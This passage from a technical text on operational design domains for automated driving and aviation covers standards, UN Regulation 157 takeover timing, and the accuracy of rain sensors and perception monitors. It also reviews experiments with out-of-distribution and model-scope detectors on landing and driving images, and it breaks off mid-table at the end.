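Developers can claim only that, for a particular version of a network and a particular camera, the failure rate is below a stated limit, at a stated confidence, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution over the ODD. The limit in this example, one error in 10,000 images, is still far too high for many uses, because at ten images a second it allows an error every 17 minutes on average. A system can combine several images, as Pai's does with a series of 12, but errors on successive images tend to occur together, so engineers cannot simply multiply the error probabilities.

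### Unknown triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is the road vehicle standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, while ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults. A triggering condition is something in a scenario that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. For example, low sun can make a network miss a pedestrian.

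Triggering conditions can occur inside the ODD. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) describes the weaknesses of a deep network as systematic and latent. It points out that new weather, new lighting or changes in how objects look can shift the data away from the training data while the system is still within the ODD.

ISO 21448 does not assume that developers know all the triggering conditions. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them:

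| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | confirm by testing | improve the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown | may become known through testing | search for them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Developers can test the triggering condition of a known hazardous scenario directly, but they have to search for unknown scenarios, for example with random combinations in simulation or long drives on real roads. Weissensteiner and Stettinger describe the aim as uncovering as many unknown hazardous situations as possible. A scenario becomes known once it is found, and manufacturers have to keep monitoring for new hazardous scenarios after release.

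This is a more realistic basis for testing than the first premise, but developers still have to decide when to stop searching. Suppose they drive 1,000 hours and meet no new triggering condition. If such encounters are independent and occur at a constant rate, the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours, provided that later driving resembles the test drives. A fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day could still average up to about 30 encounters a day.

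## Measuring operating conditions at run time

Test results apply only while the car is inside its ODD, however extensive the tests were. The conditions around the vehicle at a given moment are its COD, which therefore has to be compared with the ODD on every drive. An attribute monitor is a run-time check that measures these conditions and makes the comparison. A solver or a few lines of code can compare the two, but it is harder to measure the conditions correctly.

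ISO 34503 seems to contradict itself on monitoring. Its scope excludes monitoring requirements, yet clause 7.2 is titled "Monitoring ODD attributes". There, ISO requires manufacturers to define attributes so that the system can detect whether it is still inside its ODD. The system, or a dispatcher supervising it, must be able to compare the ODD with the COD. ISO also expects monitoring to forecast an approaching boundary "with sufficient time buffer".

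The two passages are compatible if clause 7.2 is a rule for writing ODDs, not for building monitors. A manufacturer that excludes ice from the ODD needs some way for the car to detect it. But ISO does not specify how accurate the measurement must be, how often the car must repeat it or how many seconds are sufficient. Manufacturers must choose these figures themselves, and the quality of the monitor depends on their choices.

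Khastgir also left monitoring out of the scope of PAS 1883, but still required the system to monitor "itself and the ODD attributes". The corresponding sentence in ISO 34503 is weaker because it states that the system "will perceive" its surroundings, not that it "shall". Both documents let a safety operator or dispatcher do the monitoring during trials, so a trial can succeed even if the car cannot detect when it leaves its ODD.

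The French transport ministry's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (DGITM, 2022) is stricter and admits only attributes that the system, or supporting equipment outside the vehicle, can measure and observe. This keeps unenforceable limits out of the ODD, but an omitted condition can still affect the vehicle. If a shuttle cannot detect ice, its ODD cannot exclude ice under this rule. Ice is then permitted if the ODD allows every condition it does not exclude.

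The manufacturer could replace "no ice" with a condition the shuttle can measure, such as "air temperature above 4 °C". This condition would keep the shuttle in its depot on many cold, dry days. It would also let the shuttle drive onto an icy bridge when the bridge's surface is below freezing but the air is at 5 °C.

### Where the values come from

ISO's three branches group attributes by what they describe. For a monitor, it is more useful to group them by how the car can find out their values:

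| Source | Example attributes | How far ahead it works | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, clock and position | road type, tunnels, elevation of the sun | the whole route | outdated map, wrong position |
| A sensor for that one quantity | air temperature, light level, own speed | not at all | noise, poor calibration, bad placement |
| A service outside the vehicle | rain further along the road, closures | minutes to hours | old data, averages over large areas, lost connection |
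| Perception by camera, lidar or radar | worn lane markings, traffic density, cyclists | as far as the sensors reach | missed or misread objects |

Attributes that come from a map are the easiest to monitor, because the car can check its whole route before it sets off. Maps are less useful for temporary conditions. For example, ISO's list includes mobile roadworks, which can appear on a motorway after the map was last updated.

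A thermometer or a light sensor measures conditions at the car, but not on the road ahead. A weather service can report conditions ahead, but its data are always slightly old. If a shower moves at 40 km/h and the data are five minutes old, the shower may be 3.3 km from its reported position. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers that distance in about 92 seconds. The car can either treat several kilometres around the shower as outside its ODD or risk driving into the rain without warning.

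#### Attributes that only perception can measure

Many of the attributes that most affect a camera network, such as worn lane markings, have no dedicated sensor, so the car has to recognise them with the same kind of equipment it uses for driving. DGITM points out that a system recognises objects at the ODD boundary reliably only if its perception is working normally. In practice, faults, fog, rain or changes in light often impair perception. A monitor that depends on perception is therefore least reliable in some of the conditions it is supposed to detect.

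For example, DGITM considers a system outside its field of use as soon as it can no longer recognise safety signs. But the car can't detect a missed sign from the camera alone. It needs a second source, such as a map of where signs stand. If the map shows a sign 50 metres ahead and the camera finds none, the sign may be hidden or gone, or the camera may be failing. Any of these is a reason for caution, even though the car can't determine the cause.

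If the perception software contains a neural network, the monitor is also a learned component, and developers have to define the conditions in which its outputs are reliable. Suppose network A detects cars and has an ODD that excludes fog, while network B classifies each image as clear or foggy. B's ODD has to extend beyond A's to include fog, because "foggy" is B's most important output. B's developers therefore need test images of thin and thick fog, on different roads and in different light.

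B's ODD also has a boundary. If B's developers used only daylight images, the car has to check for daylight before it can rely on B. Adding a network C that recognises daylight wouldn't solve this, since C would need an ODD as well. The car can instead work out whether the sun is up from the time and its position, without another network. For other attributes, it's harder to find a simple measurement that can replace a network.

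It also helps if the monitor uses a different sensor from the component it protects, because a fault in a shared camera can cause errors in both. A lidar loses much of its signal in fog, so it gives the car partly independent evidence of fog. But its signal also weakens when its cover is dirty, so a drop in signal alone does not show whether the cause is fog or dirt.

### A rain sensor with an error of 2 mm/h

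Even an attribute with its own sensor is hard to monitor close to its limit. Suppose an ODD allows rain up to 10 mm/h, as in the Capri sample, and the car has a rain sensor. Its readings scatter around the true rainfall in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 mm/h. The monitor raises an alarm if a reading is above a threshold $\tau$. If the true rainfall is $r$, the probability that the monitor accepts it is

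$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - r}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With the threshold at the limit itself, $\tau = 10$, true rainfall of 12 mm/h gives $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. About one reading in six would therefore show forbidden rain as permitted.

An obvious remedy is to set the alarm below the limit:

| True rainfall | Inside the ODD? | Accepted, alarm above 10 | Accepted, alarm above 8 | Accepted, alarm above 6 |
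|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm/h | yes | 99.9% | 98% | 84% |
| 8 mm/h | yes | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 10.5 mm/h | no | 40% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 12 mm/h | no | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

With the alarm set at 6 mm/h, the monitor accepts rainfall of 12 mm/h only 0.1% of the time. But it also rejects rainfall of 8 mm/h, which the ODD permits, 84% of the time. The manufacturer designed and tested the car for rain up to 10 mm/h, but customers can seldom use it in more than 6 mm/h.

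The manufacturer could instead leave the alarm at 10 mm/h and test the car in heavier rain. The monitor would then accept rainfall of 16 mm/h only 0.1% of the time. If the car also drives safely in rain between 10 and 16 mm/h, readings that wrongly show permitted rain do little harm. This approach requires more test drives, but customers can use more of the ODD. The range of conditions to test becomes wider than the ODD, by an amount that depends on the sensor's accuracy. The speed limiter example needed no such margin because it ignored errors in the speed sensor.

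#### Combining several readings

A monitor normally takes many readings during a drive, which makes it less likely to miss a violation entirely but more likely to raise at least one false alarm. In rain of 12 mm/h, with the alarm set at 10 mm/h, the chance that three independent readings all look permitted is 0.4%. In permitted rain of 8 mm/h, the chance of at least one alarm in ten readings is 82%. If the car requested a handover at every alarm, the driver would have little reason to use the system in the rain.

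Averaging reduces both errors. The average of 16 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.5 mm/h. With the alarm threshold at 9 mm/h, the monitor would almost never accept 12 mm/h and would accept 8 mm/h about 98% of the time. But if the sensor delivers an independent reading every ten seconds, 16 readings take 160 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels 5.8 km in that time, which may take it from one side of a shower to the other.

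Averaging also does not remove an error that is the same in every reading. If a leaf covers part of the sensor and makes every reading 30% too low, rain of 12 mm/h reads as 8.4 mm/h on average, however many readings the car combines. A failed sensor that reports zero is worse, because the car can treat a missing value as a reason to stop but would accept zero as dry weather.

### Responding to an exit

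When the monitor detects or forecasts an ODD exit, the car has to do something about it. ISO lists three responses:

- The system can issue a transition demand, a request for a human to take over.
- It can switch to a degraded mode, in which it continues to drive with lower performance, for example more slowly.
- It can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stable, stopped state.

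A transition demand is of little use without a person who is ready to drive. Khastgir suggests it only for Level 3, where such a person is in the car. A robotaxi without a driver has to slow down, stop or find another route.

A degraded mode is safe to use only if its developers designed it for the current conditions. If it starts to rain while ISO's example car is doing 70 km/h, slowing to 40 km/h brings the car back inside its ODD. But slowing down does not help if it starts to snow and the ODD excludes snow at every speed.

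French traffic rules also require the system to forecast its operating conditions. According to DGITM's summary, a system must request a handover when its own state or the conditions of use no longer permit it to drive, and also when it expects that the conditions will probably stop being met. The word "probably" does not specify how sure the system must be. With the same forecasts, a system that requests a handover at 10% probability would interrupt its driver much more often than one that does so at 60%.

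### UN Regulation 157

The clearest figures for these responses are in the UN rules for automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane and hand control back to the driver when necessary. According to the United Nations, Regulation 157 took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h, while the amended text, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023).

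The regulation sets the outer limits of such a system's ODD, and the manufacturer declares the conditions within those limits for which it designed the system. The outer limits include a restriction to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. A car can check both conditions on a map if the map records them.

The weather rule is much vaguer. The driver may activate the system only if "the environmental and infrastructural conditions allow the operation". The rule sets no limit on rain or fog, so the manufacturer has to set one. The driver must also be seated, belted and available to take over, the data recorder must be working, and the system must have passed its self-check. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system generally has to issue a transition demand immediately.

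#### Ten seconds of warning

Under the regulation, the system must keep driving after the demand starts and intensify the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. During the manoeuvre, it should brake at no more than 4 m/s², except very briefly or after a severe failure.

For a car that keeps its speed of 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, until the manoeuvre starts, and then brakes at 4 m/s², this gives:

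| Time | Event | Distance since the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | transition demand starts | 0 m |
| 4 s | latest time for the stronger warning | 144 m |
| 10 s | earliest normal start of the manoeuvre | 361 m |
| 19 s | standstill | 524 m |

The last figure is the sum of 361 metres and the braking distance, $v^2/2a = 36.1^2/8 \approx 163$ metres.

The regulation distinguishes planned events from unplanned ones. A planned event, such as the motorway exit where the journey ends, is known in advance. The system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never reacts. This is easy with a map, even at 130 km/h, when the system must issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit unless the car slows down earlier.

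An unplanned event is one that the system cannot foresee but that is likely to happen at some point. The regulation's examples include bad weather, roadworks and missing lane markings. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event, which may be very late. At 130 km/h, the sensors must be able to recognise a target at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds. If the car detects missing lane markings at that distance and doesn't slow down, it reaches the unmarked stretch almost 6 seconds before the manoeuvre may normally start. It then travels another 374 metres without markings before it stops.

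The regulation allows for this. If lane markings are not visible during the manoeuvre, the car should follow an appropriate path based on the surrounding traffic and road. The system therefore has to drive outside its ODD for hundreds of metres after its monitor has found the conditions unsuitable. Tests confined to the ODD provide no evidence of how it drives over that distance. Developers need evidence from outside the ODD, as they do with the inaccurate rain sensor, but here the reason is the time the car takes to stop.

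A limit with a duration can give the system more warning. In ISO's example, an ODD allows heavy rain for up to two minutes. A car that needs 19 seconds to hand over control or stop could issue its takeover demand after 101 seconds of heavy rain and come to a stop as the two minutes end. If the rain stops after 110 seconds, the interruption will have been unnecessary. The developers also need evidence that the car can drive safely in heavy rain for the full two minutes.

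#### Monitoring range instead of weather

Regulation 157 also requires the system to detect conditions that reduce its detection range, the distance at which it can reliably recognise a target, and to compensate for them. The system can do this without measuring rain or fog, and it can compensate by refusing to start, handing over to the driver or slowing down. The regulation requires a minimum range for each maximum speed, including 60 metres at 80 km/h, 90 metres at 100 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. If fog shortens the range from 150 to 60 metres, a system that follows these figures would have to slow from 130 to 80 km/h.

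Monitoring range has a clear advantage over monitoring weather, because one number reflects the combined effect of fog, spray, a dirty lens and any other cause, listed or not. But the current range is hard to measure. The regulation requires the system to confirm its performance at all times, for example by having detected an object at the declared distance at least once since the vehicle started. This happens often on a busy motorway, but on an empty one the system may detect nothing at 150 metres because nothing is there. A detection made in clear air half an hour ago is also weak evidence of the range in fog now.

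Range measures how far the system can see, not whether it correctly interprets what it sees. A network that mistakes a white lorry for sky at 40 metres may still recognise other vehicles at 150 metres. The self-check could then pass shortly before the car reaches the lorry.

#### Where the car stops

Stopping can be dangerous too, especially in a motorway lane in fog. The regulation therefore permits speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. The system must choose the stopping place with the lowest achievable risk. Once the car has stopped, its hazard lights stay on, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine is restarted.

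### The new UN regulation on automated driving systems

The global rules adopted in June 2026 cover a much wider range of vehicles and driving than lane keeping. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the new UN regulation as number 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying agreement of the regulation on 30 July 2026. It will enter into force on the date specified in its text for every party that has not objected or opted out, so for now Regulation 157 is still the one in force.

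According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits systems whose ODDs differ widely, because a limit that makes sense for a motorway car may be meaningless for a shuttle. But it also gives manufacturers more to justify. If their safety case depends on the car detecting heavy rain, they have to explain how accurately the car measures rain and how much warning it gets.

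There is also still no common way to describe ODDs. GlobalAutoRegs lists an ODD description taxonomy as a subject that the original versions did not address. Two manufacturers could both exclude "heavy rain" but mean different amounts, measured over different intervals. An approval authority would have to compare their sensors and thresholds case by case.

Manufacturers may be able to choose between the two regimes for lane keeping. A proposed supplement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if the system is approved as a feature under the new regulation.

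### Exits in service

When a car may have left its ODD on a public road, it is useful to ask whether the ODD included the condition, whether the car could measure it, and whether the car did so. The answers show whether the fault lay with the people who wrote the ODD, the available sensors or the monitor.

A car's records may not show whether or why it left its operational design domain. Regulation 157 requires a data recorder to log every transition demand and its cause, but the prescribed causes are broad categories. Rain and missing lane markings both count as an "unplanned event", so the entry need not identify which one triggered the demand. If the monitor fails to detect an exit from the domain, there is no demand to log, and investigators need other evidence.

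#### Tesla and the road with junctions

The best-known dispute over an ODD concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash with a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida.

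Tesla replied to the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. The NTSB disagreed and, in its report on the second crash, listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing factor.

Tesla's guidance to drivers included the condition, describing the steering function as intended for highways and roads with limited access. The condition was also measurable, since maps typically contain junctions and road types. Both crashes happened on highways that other traffic could cross, but the drivers were able to use Autopilot there. Either the car did not check whether traffic could cross the road, or the result did not prevent activation.

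Tesla's reply is partly right, because SAE does leave that decision to the driver. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, also leaves responsibility with the driver. But SAE's definition of an ODD covers driving automation features at every level, so the limits still apply at Level 2, where the driver has to enforce them.

The car can also have a lock while the driver remains responsible. With the lock that Khastgir recommends for Levels 1 and 2, drivers would still have to supervise the feature inside its ODD. A lock based on a map would sometimes fail, for instance by switching the feature off on a motorway that the map has wrongly classified. The handover should therefore be designed carefully, but such failures are a weak reason to omit a check for an attribute that is so easy to look up.

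A lock would have kept Autopilot off on both roads. The fact that the system was outside its design conditions does not show whether the drivers would then have seen the lorries in time.

#### Robotaxis and fireworks in San Francisco

There is often less evidence for driverless taxis. Validas (2026), a company that sells help with safety cases, describes heavy congestion in San Francisco during the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Some people who watched videos of the congestion on social media blamed Waymo's driverless cars for adding to it. Validas reports no injuries. It suggests that crowds, road closures and emergency vehicles are difficult to capture in an ODD that Waymo describes abstractly enough to reuse in several cities.

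That is plausible, but Validas doesn't show that any car left its ODD, because it cites neither vehicle data nor a limit on traffic density in Waymo's ODD. A car stuck in a jam may still be inside its ODD, blocked by traffic like the human-driven cars around it.

The conditions that evening are on ISO's list, which includes traffic, special vehicles and temporary traffic management zones, but a car can measure some conditions better than others. It can detect the crowd on its own street, but not that the next ten streets are just as full. The operator can notice this more easily because it can compare the positions and speeds of the whole fleet. Validas does not report what Waymo's cars or staff measured that evening.

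An event like this also changes the effect of stopping. Traffic can usually get past one taxi that leaves its ODD and stops at the kerb, but if a hundred taxis meet the same crowd and all stop, they may block the streets that ambulances need. Stopping can therefore be low-risk for each car but bad for the fleet, so operators have reason to act before the cars reach the boundary. The date and place of a fireworks display are public weeks in advance, and a clock and a map are enough to keep the cars away without a network that recognises crowds.

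## Detecting unfamiliar inputs at run time

Engineers can check what the network receives instead of measuring the conditions around the car. An input monitor is a run-time check on a component's raw input, internal state or output. It can sometimes detect problems that no ODD attribute describes, such as smashed insects on a lens.

An input monitor compares new images with a reference, usually the training data, and does not need a list of conditions. It therefore detects images that are unlike the training data. These images may still be inside the ODD, and the network may still handle them correctly.

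### Three boundaries that do not coincide

Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for image $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer. Three sets of images matter for a monitor:

- $X_D$, the images the network can receive inside the ODD,
- $X_T$, the images that come from the same distribution as the training data, and
- $X_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, the images the network handles correctly.

An image outside $X_T$ is out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call $X_f$ the scope of the model, so an image that the network gets wrong is out-of-model-scope (OMS). An image can be outside any one of these sets while remaining inside the other two:

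| Image | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Correct output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary street in Hamburg, for a car whose ODD is limited to Munich | no | yes | yes |
| A van in a colour missing from the training data, which the network detects | yes | no | yes |
| An ordinary blue van, which the network misses | yes | yes | no |

The distinction is useful because each problem has a different remedy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. More pictures would help with the rare sign, but the last problem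 calls for different training settings.

$X_T$ is the hardest of the three boundaries to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles and gave them to a network trained on the originals. It classified 93.7% of the unaltered images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. No factor marks the point where the images stop being like the training data. Only the training images are indisputably familiar, but the network misclassified 127 of the 50,000, so an image can be completely familiar and still outside the model's scope.

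Guérin and colleagues also tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They simulated one for two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, using the dataset labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every other image. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many images that the network handled correctly.

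They conclude that engineers should judge monitors by how many errors they catch. This is the right measure for monitors meant to catch errors, but a safety case also needs a way to tell when its test evidence no longer applies. If a component was tested in Munich, a correct answer on one Hamburg street does not show that the test evidence applies in Hamburg.

### How detectors score an image

#### Output confidence

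A network that sorts images into classes usually calculates a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts the network's class scores into confidences $p_k$. If the scores for car, lorry and bicycle are 4, 1 and 0, the confidence for car is 0.94. The simplest detector rejects an image when the highest $p_k$ is below a threshold. Another uses the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is high when the network spreads its confidence over many classes.

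These detectors need no extra training, but *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) warns that softmax values can be overconfident on OOD data. One reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 14, 11 and 10 also give the car class a softmax value of 0.94, although all three scores are much higher than before. If the network has no class for horses, a horse may get low scores for every class and still be classified as a car with 94% confidence.

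The energy score, one of the methods Guérin and colleagues tested, depends on the overall level of the scores. It is based on $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is about 4.1 for the lower scores and 14.1 for the higher ones. If training images usually give values near 14, a value of 4.1 is a reason to reject the image.

#### Distance in feature space

Inside the network, each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. Let $h(x)$ be the features of image $x$ at a late layer. Engineers calculate the mean $\mu_k$ of the features for each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

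$$d(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_k)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_k)}$$

and the detector rejects the image if $d(x)$ is too large. The kernel method for measured conditions uses the same kind of squared distance in its bell curves.

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second, because a high value of one feature rarely occurs with a low value of the other.

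#### Activation ranges

An activation-range monitor records the lowest and highest value of each feature over the training images. At run time, it raises an alarm if any feature falls outside its range. This works like the speed limiter's check for 0 to 250, but the features have no known meaning.

The ranges form a box, whose corners can contain no training images. If two features each ranged from −3 to 3 in training, the monitor accepts (2, −2) even if no training image had values close to that pair. Engineers can reduce the empty space by grouping the training images and drawing a smaller box around each group. Guérin and colleagues also suggest leaving out training images that the network misclassified, since these are often outliers that stretch the box. In their tests, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

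#### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a second network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train it on the same kind of images as the main network. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image, the reconstruction error is

$$e(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The autoencoder has learnt to compress familiar scenes, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. But a small error is weak evidence that the scene is familiar. For example, thick fog produces an almost uniform grey image, which may be easy to reconstruct even if the training data contained no fog.

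Most researchers call all of these methods OOD detectors, but Dario and colleagues reserve that term for monitors that examine only the input and its metadata. They class any monitor that uses the network's features or outputs as an OMS monitor, because an unusual feature value may come from an unusual image or from the network misinterpreting an ordinary one.

### An experiment with three monitors

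Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on the runway-finding network of a landing system. They took the ODD from Cappi and colleagues, including the six limits on the aircraft's position and angle.

The data came from LARD, a public collection of landing images. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 synthetic training images (64%) were within the ODD's six limits. Dario and colleagues removed the images outside the limits and split the rest by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of another 79 runways.

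The network was a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, and it drew a rectangle around the runway. The rectangle counted as correct only if its overlap with the true rectangle was at least 70% of the total area the two rectangles covered. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a rectangle in the wrong place.

The monitors worked one after another:

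1. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the six limits. It used recorded values, on the assumption that a real aircraft would get them from satellite positioning and motion sensors. It could not check the weather.
2. The OOD monitor calculated four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (here a measure of how varied the image is) and the amount of edges. It rejected the image if any property was in the extreme tails of the training distribution, such as the outermost 1%.
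3. The OMS monitor checked whether the network's raw scores for each detection fell inside boxes built from correct training detections.

Dario and colleagues report three measures, each as a share of all test images. Safety gain is the share of images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitor rejected.

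| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| all three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the three kinds of monitor caught 48% of the errors (0.097 of 0.202), while each one alone caught between 20% and 23%. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, since the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. That sum is 0.127, so about a quarter of it is lost to overlap.

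The three monitors together rejected 41% of all images, most of which the network had handled correctly. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The error rate among accepted images was 17.7% (0.105/0.592), compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The OMS monitor alone reduced this rate to 18.1% while rejecting only 11% of images.

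The table also shows that being outside the ODD limits barely predicted the network's errors in this test set. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images, and the network was wrong on 22% of those, compared with 20% of the images inside the limits. With 2,212 images, a difference this small could be chance. Even so, an aircraft outside the limits has left the conditions covered by its test evidence.

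#### Fog, blur and noise

In a further test, Dario and colleagues altered the images in five ways, each at three strengths, which gave 15 versions of the test set. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes, although the written ODD excludes fog. Adding safety gain to availability cost gives the share of images that each of the other monitors rejected:

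| Test images | Network wrong | Rejected by OOD monitor | Rejected by OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| light fog | 24% | 40% | 13% |
| medium fog | 26% | 79% | 14% |
| heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 17% |
| medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 17% |
| light noise | 32% | almost 100% | 15% |

The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, which uses four simple image properties, detected heavy fog well. It did much worse on light fog, and it rejected 19% of images even when nothing was wrong.

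Frosted blur, which makes an image look as if it were taken through frosted glass, almost doubled the network's error rate. The OOD monitor rejected no more of these images than of the unaltered ones, probably because medium blur left the four properties within their usual ranges. But it rejected nearly all of the images with light noise, even though the network still handled 68% of them correctly.

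Dario and colleagues accept such high rejection rates because corrupted images are rare in practice. This argument is reasonable for noise from a faulty camera but does not justify the false alarms on unaltered images. They acknowledge that the monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

### Matching a detector to the ODD

The four image properties come from earlier flight tests at DLR. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a drone in place of an air taxi, with a network to detect people on the landing site. They used puppets in place of real people. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 m/s, but the network's ODD covered only heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10° of straight down.

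They found that monitoring could support both performance and safety. The drone example also shows why a system may need both kinds of monitor. At 80 metres, people take up far fewer pixels than at 50, but the image's brightness may hardly change, so an altimeter is the better check, though it cannot detect a badly overexposed image. According to Torens and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires monitoring of both the ODD and the data distribution.

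More powerful image features can help when four properties are not enough. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used features from large networks that other developers had trained on very varied images. They modelled how these features were distributed over a driving network's training images, then scored new images by how typical their features were. They compared four of these large networks with seven established methods on 12 datasets, including foggy scenes and unexpected objects on the road. The new method recognised unfamiliar images better, and filtering out the images it flagged improved the results of a network that labels every pixel.

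This result is promising for unanticipated changes, because the model of the distribution is built without examples of unfamiliar images. However, Keser and colleagues set the alarm threshold with a few unfamiliar examples, so the number of false alarms still depends partly on which examples engineers choose.

Another approach is to describe the ODD to a model in words. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that process both images and text could recognise 232 conditions without special training. Most were scenery, road markings and signs, and 12 were kinds of weather. The models did best when their instructions defined each condition, asked for step-by-step reasoning and divided the task among several "expert" roles. With this approach, engineers could add a condition to the ODD by describing it, without training a new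 network.

The test contained ten images per condition, mostly taken in daytime and chosen to show the condition clearly. Ünal and colleagues labelled each image with only its main condition, so they could measure how often a model found that condition but not how often it reported one that wasn't there. Developers would need both figures to use such a model to detect snow in a car.

#### Cheng's requirements

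None of these methods ensures that the detector's boundary matches the ODD. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, turn this into a requirement. Let $A$ be the set of images that the detector accepts, and $C$ the set on which the network is certain of its answer. They require

$$A \subseteq X_D \quad\text{and}\quad A \subseteq C$$

so the detector must reject every image from outside the ODD and every image on which the network is uncertain. When the network is certain, its error rate must also be below a stated limit. Developers can test the two conditions separately. For the safety claim, it may then be enough to show that the error rate on accepted images is below the limit. In the landing experiment, that rate was 17.7%.

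A detector that rejects everything satisfies both conditions, so developers also need a limit on false alarms. Meeting the first condition can cause many of them. For a car limited to Munich, the detector would have to reject every Munich street that could equally well be in Hamburg. The same problem occurs near a rainfall limit, where images from either side can look alike.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that standard detectors could tell Munich from other German cities. They recommend specifying the domain by features visible in an image, such as weather or the appearance of pedestrians. To check whether the system is in Munich, a satellite position and a map would work much better than any judgement of the image.

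One way to decide whether a network is certain about an image is to add small random changes and check whether its predictions stay the same. This avoids relying on the network's own confidence, which can be too high. The test is useful, but a network can still be consistently wrong, for instance if it mistakes a white lorry for sky in every altered version. The test must therefore also check whether the original prediction was correct, as Cheng and colleagues propose, which requires labelled images.

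### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is outside the ODD, and a detector flags 95% of those inputs. It also falsely flags 5% of the inputs inside the ODD. Out of 100,000 inputs, it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
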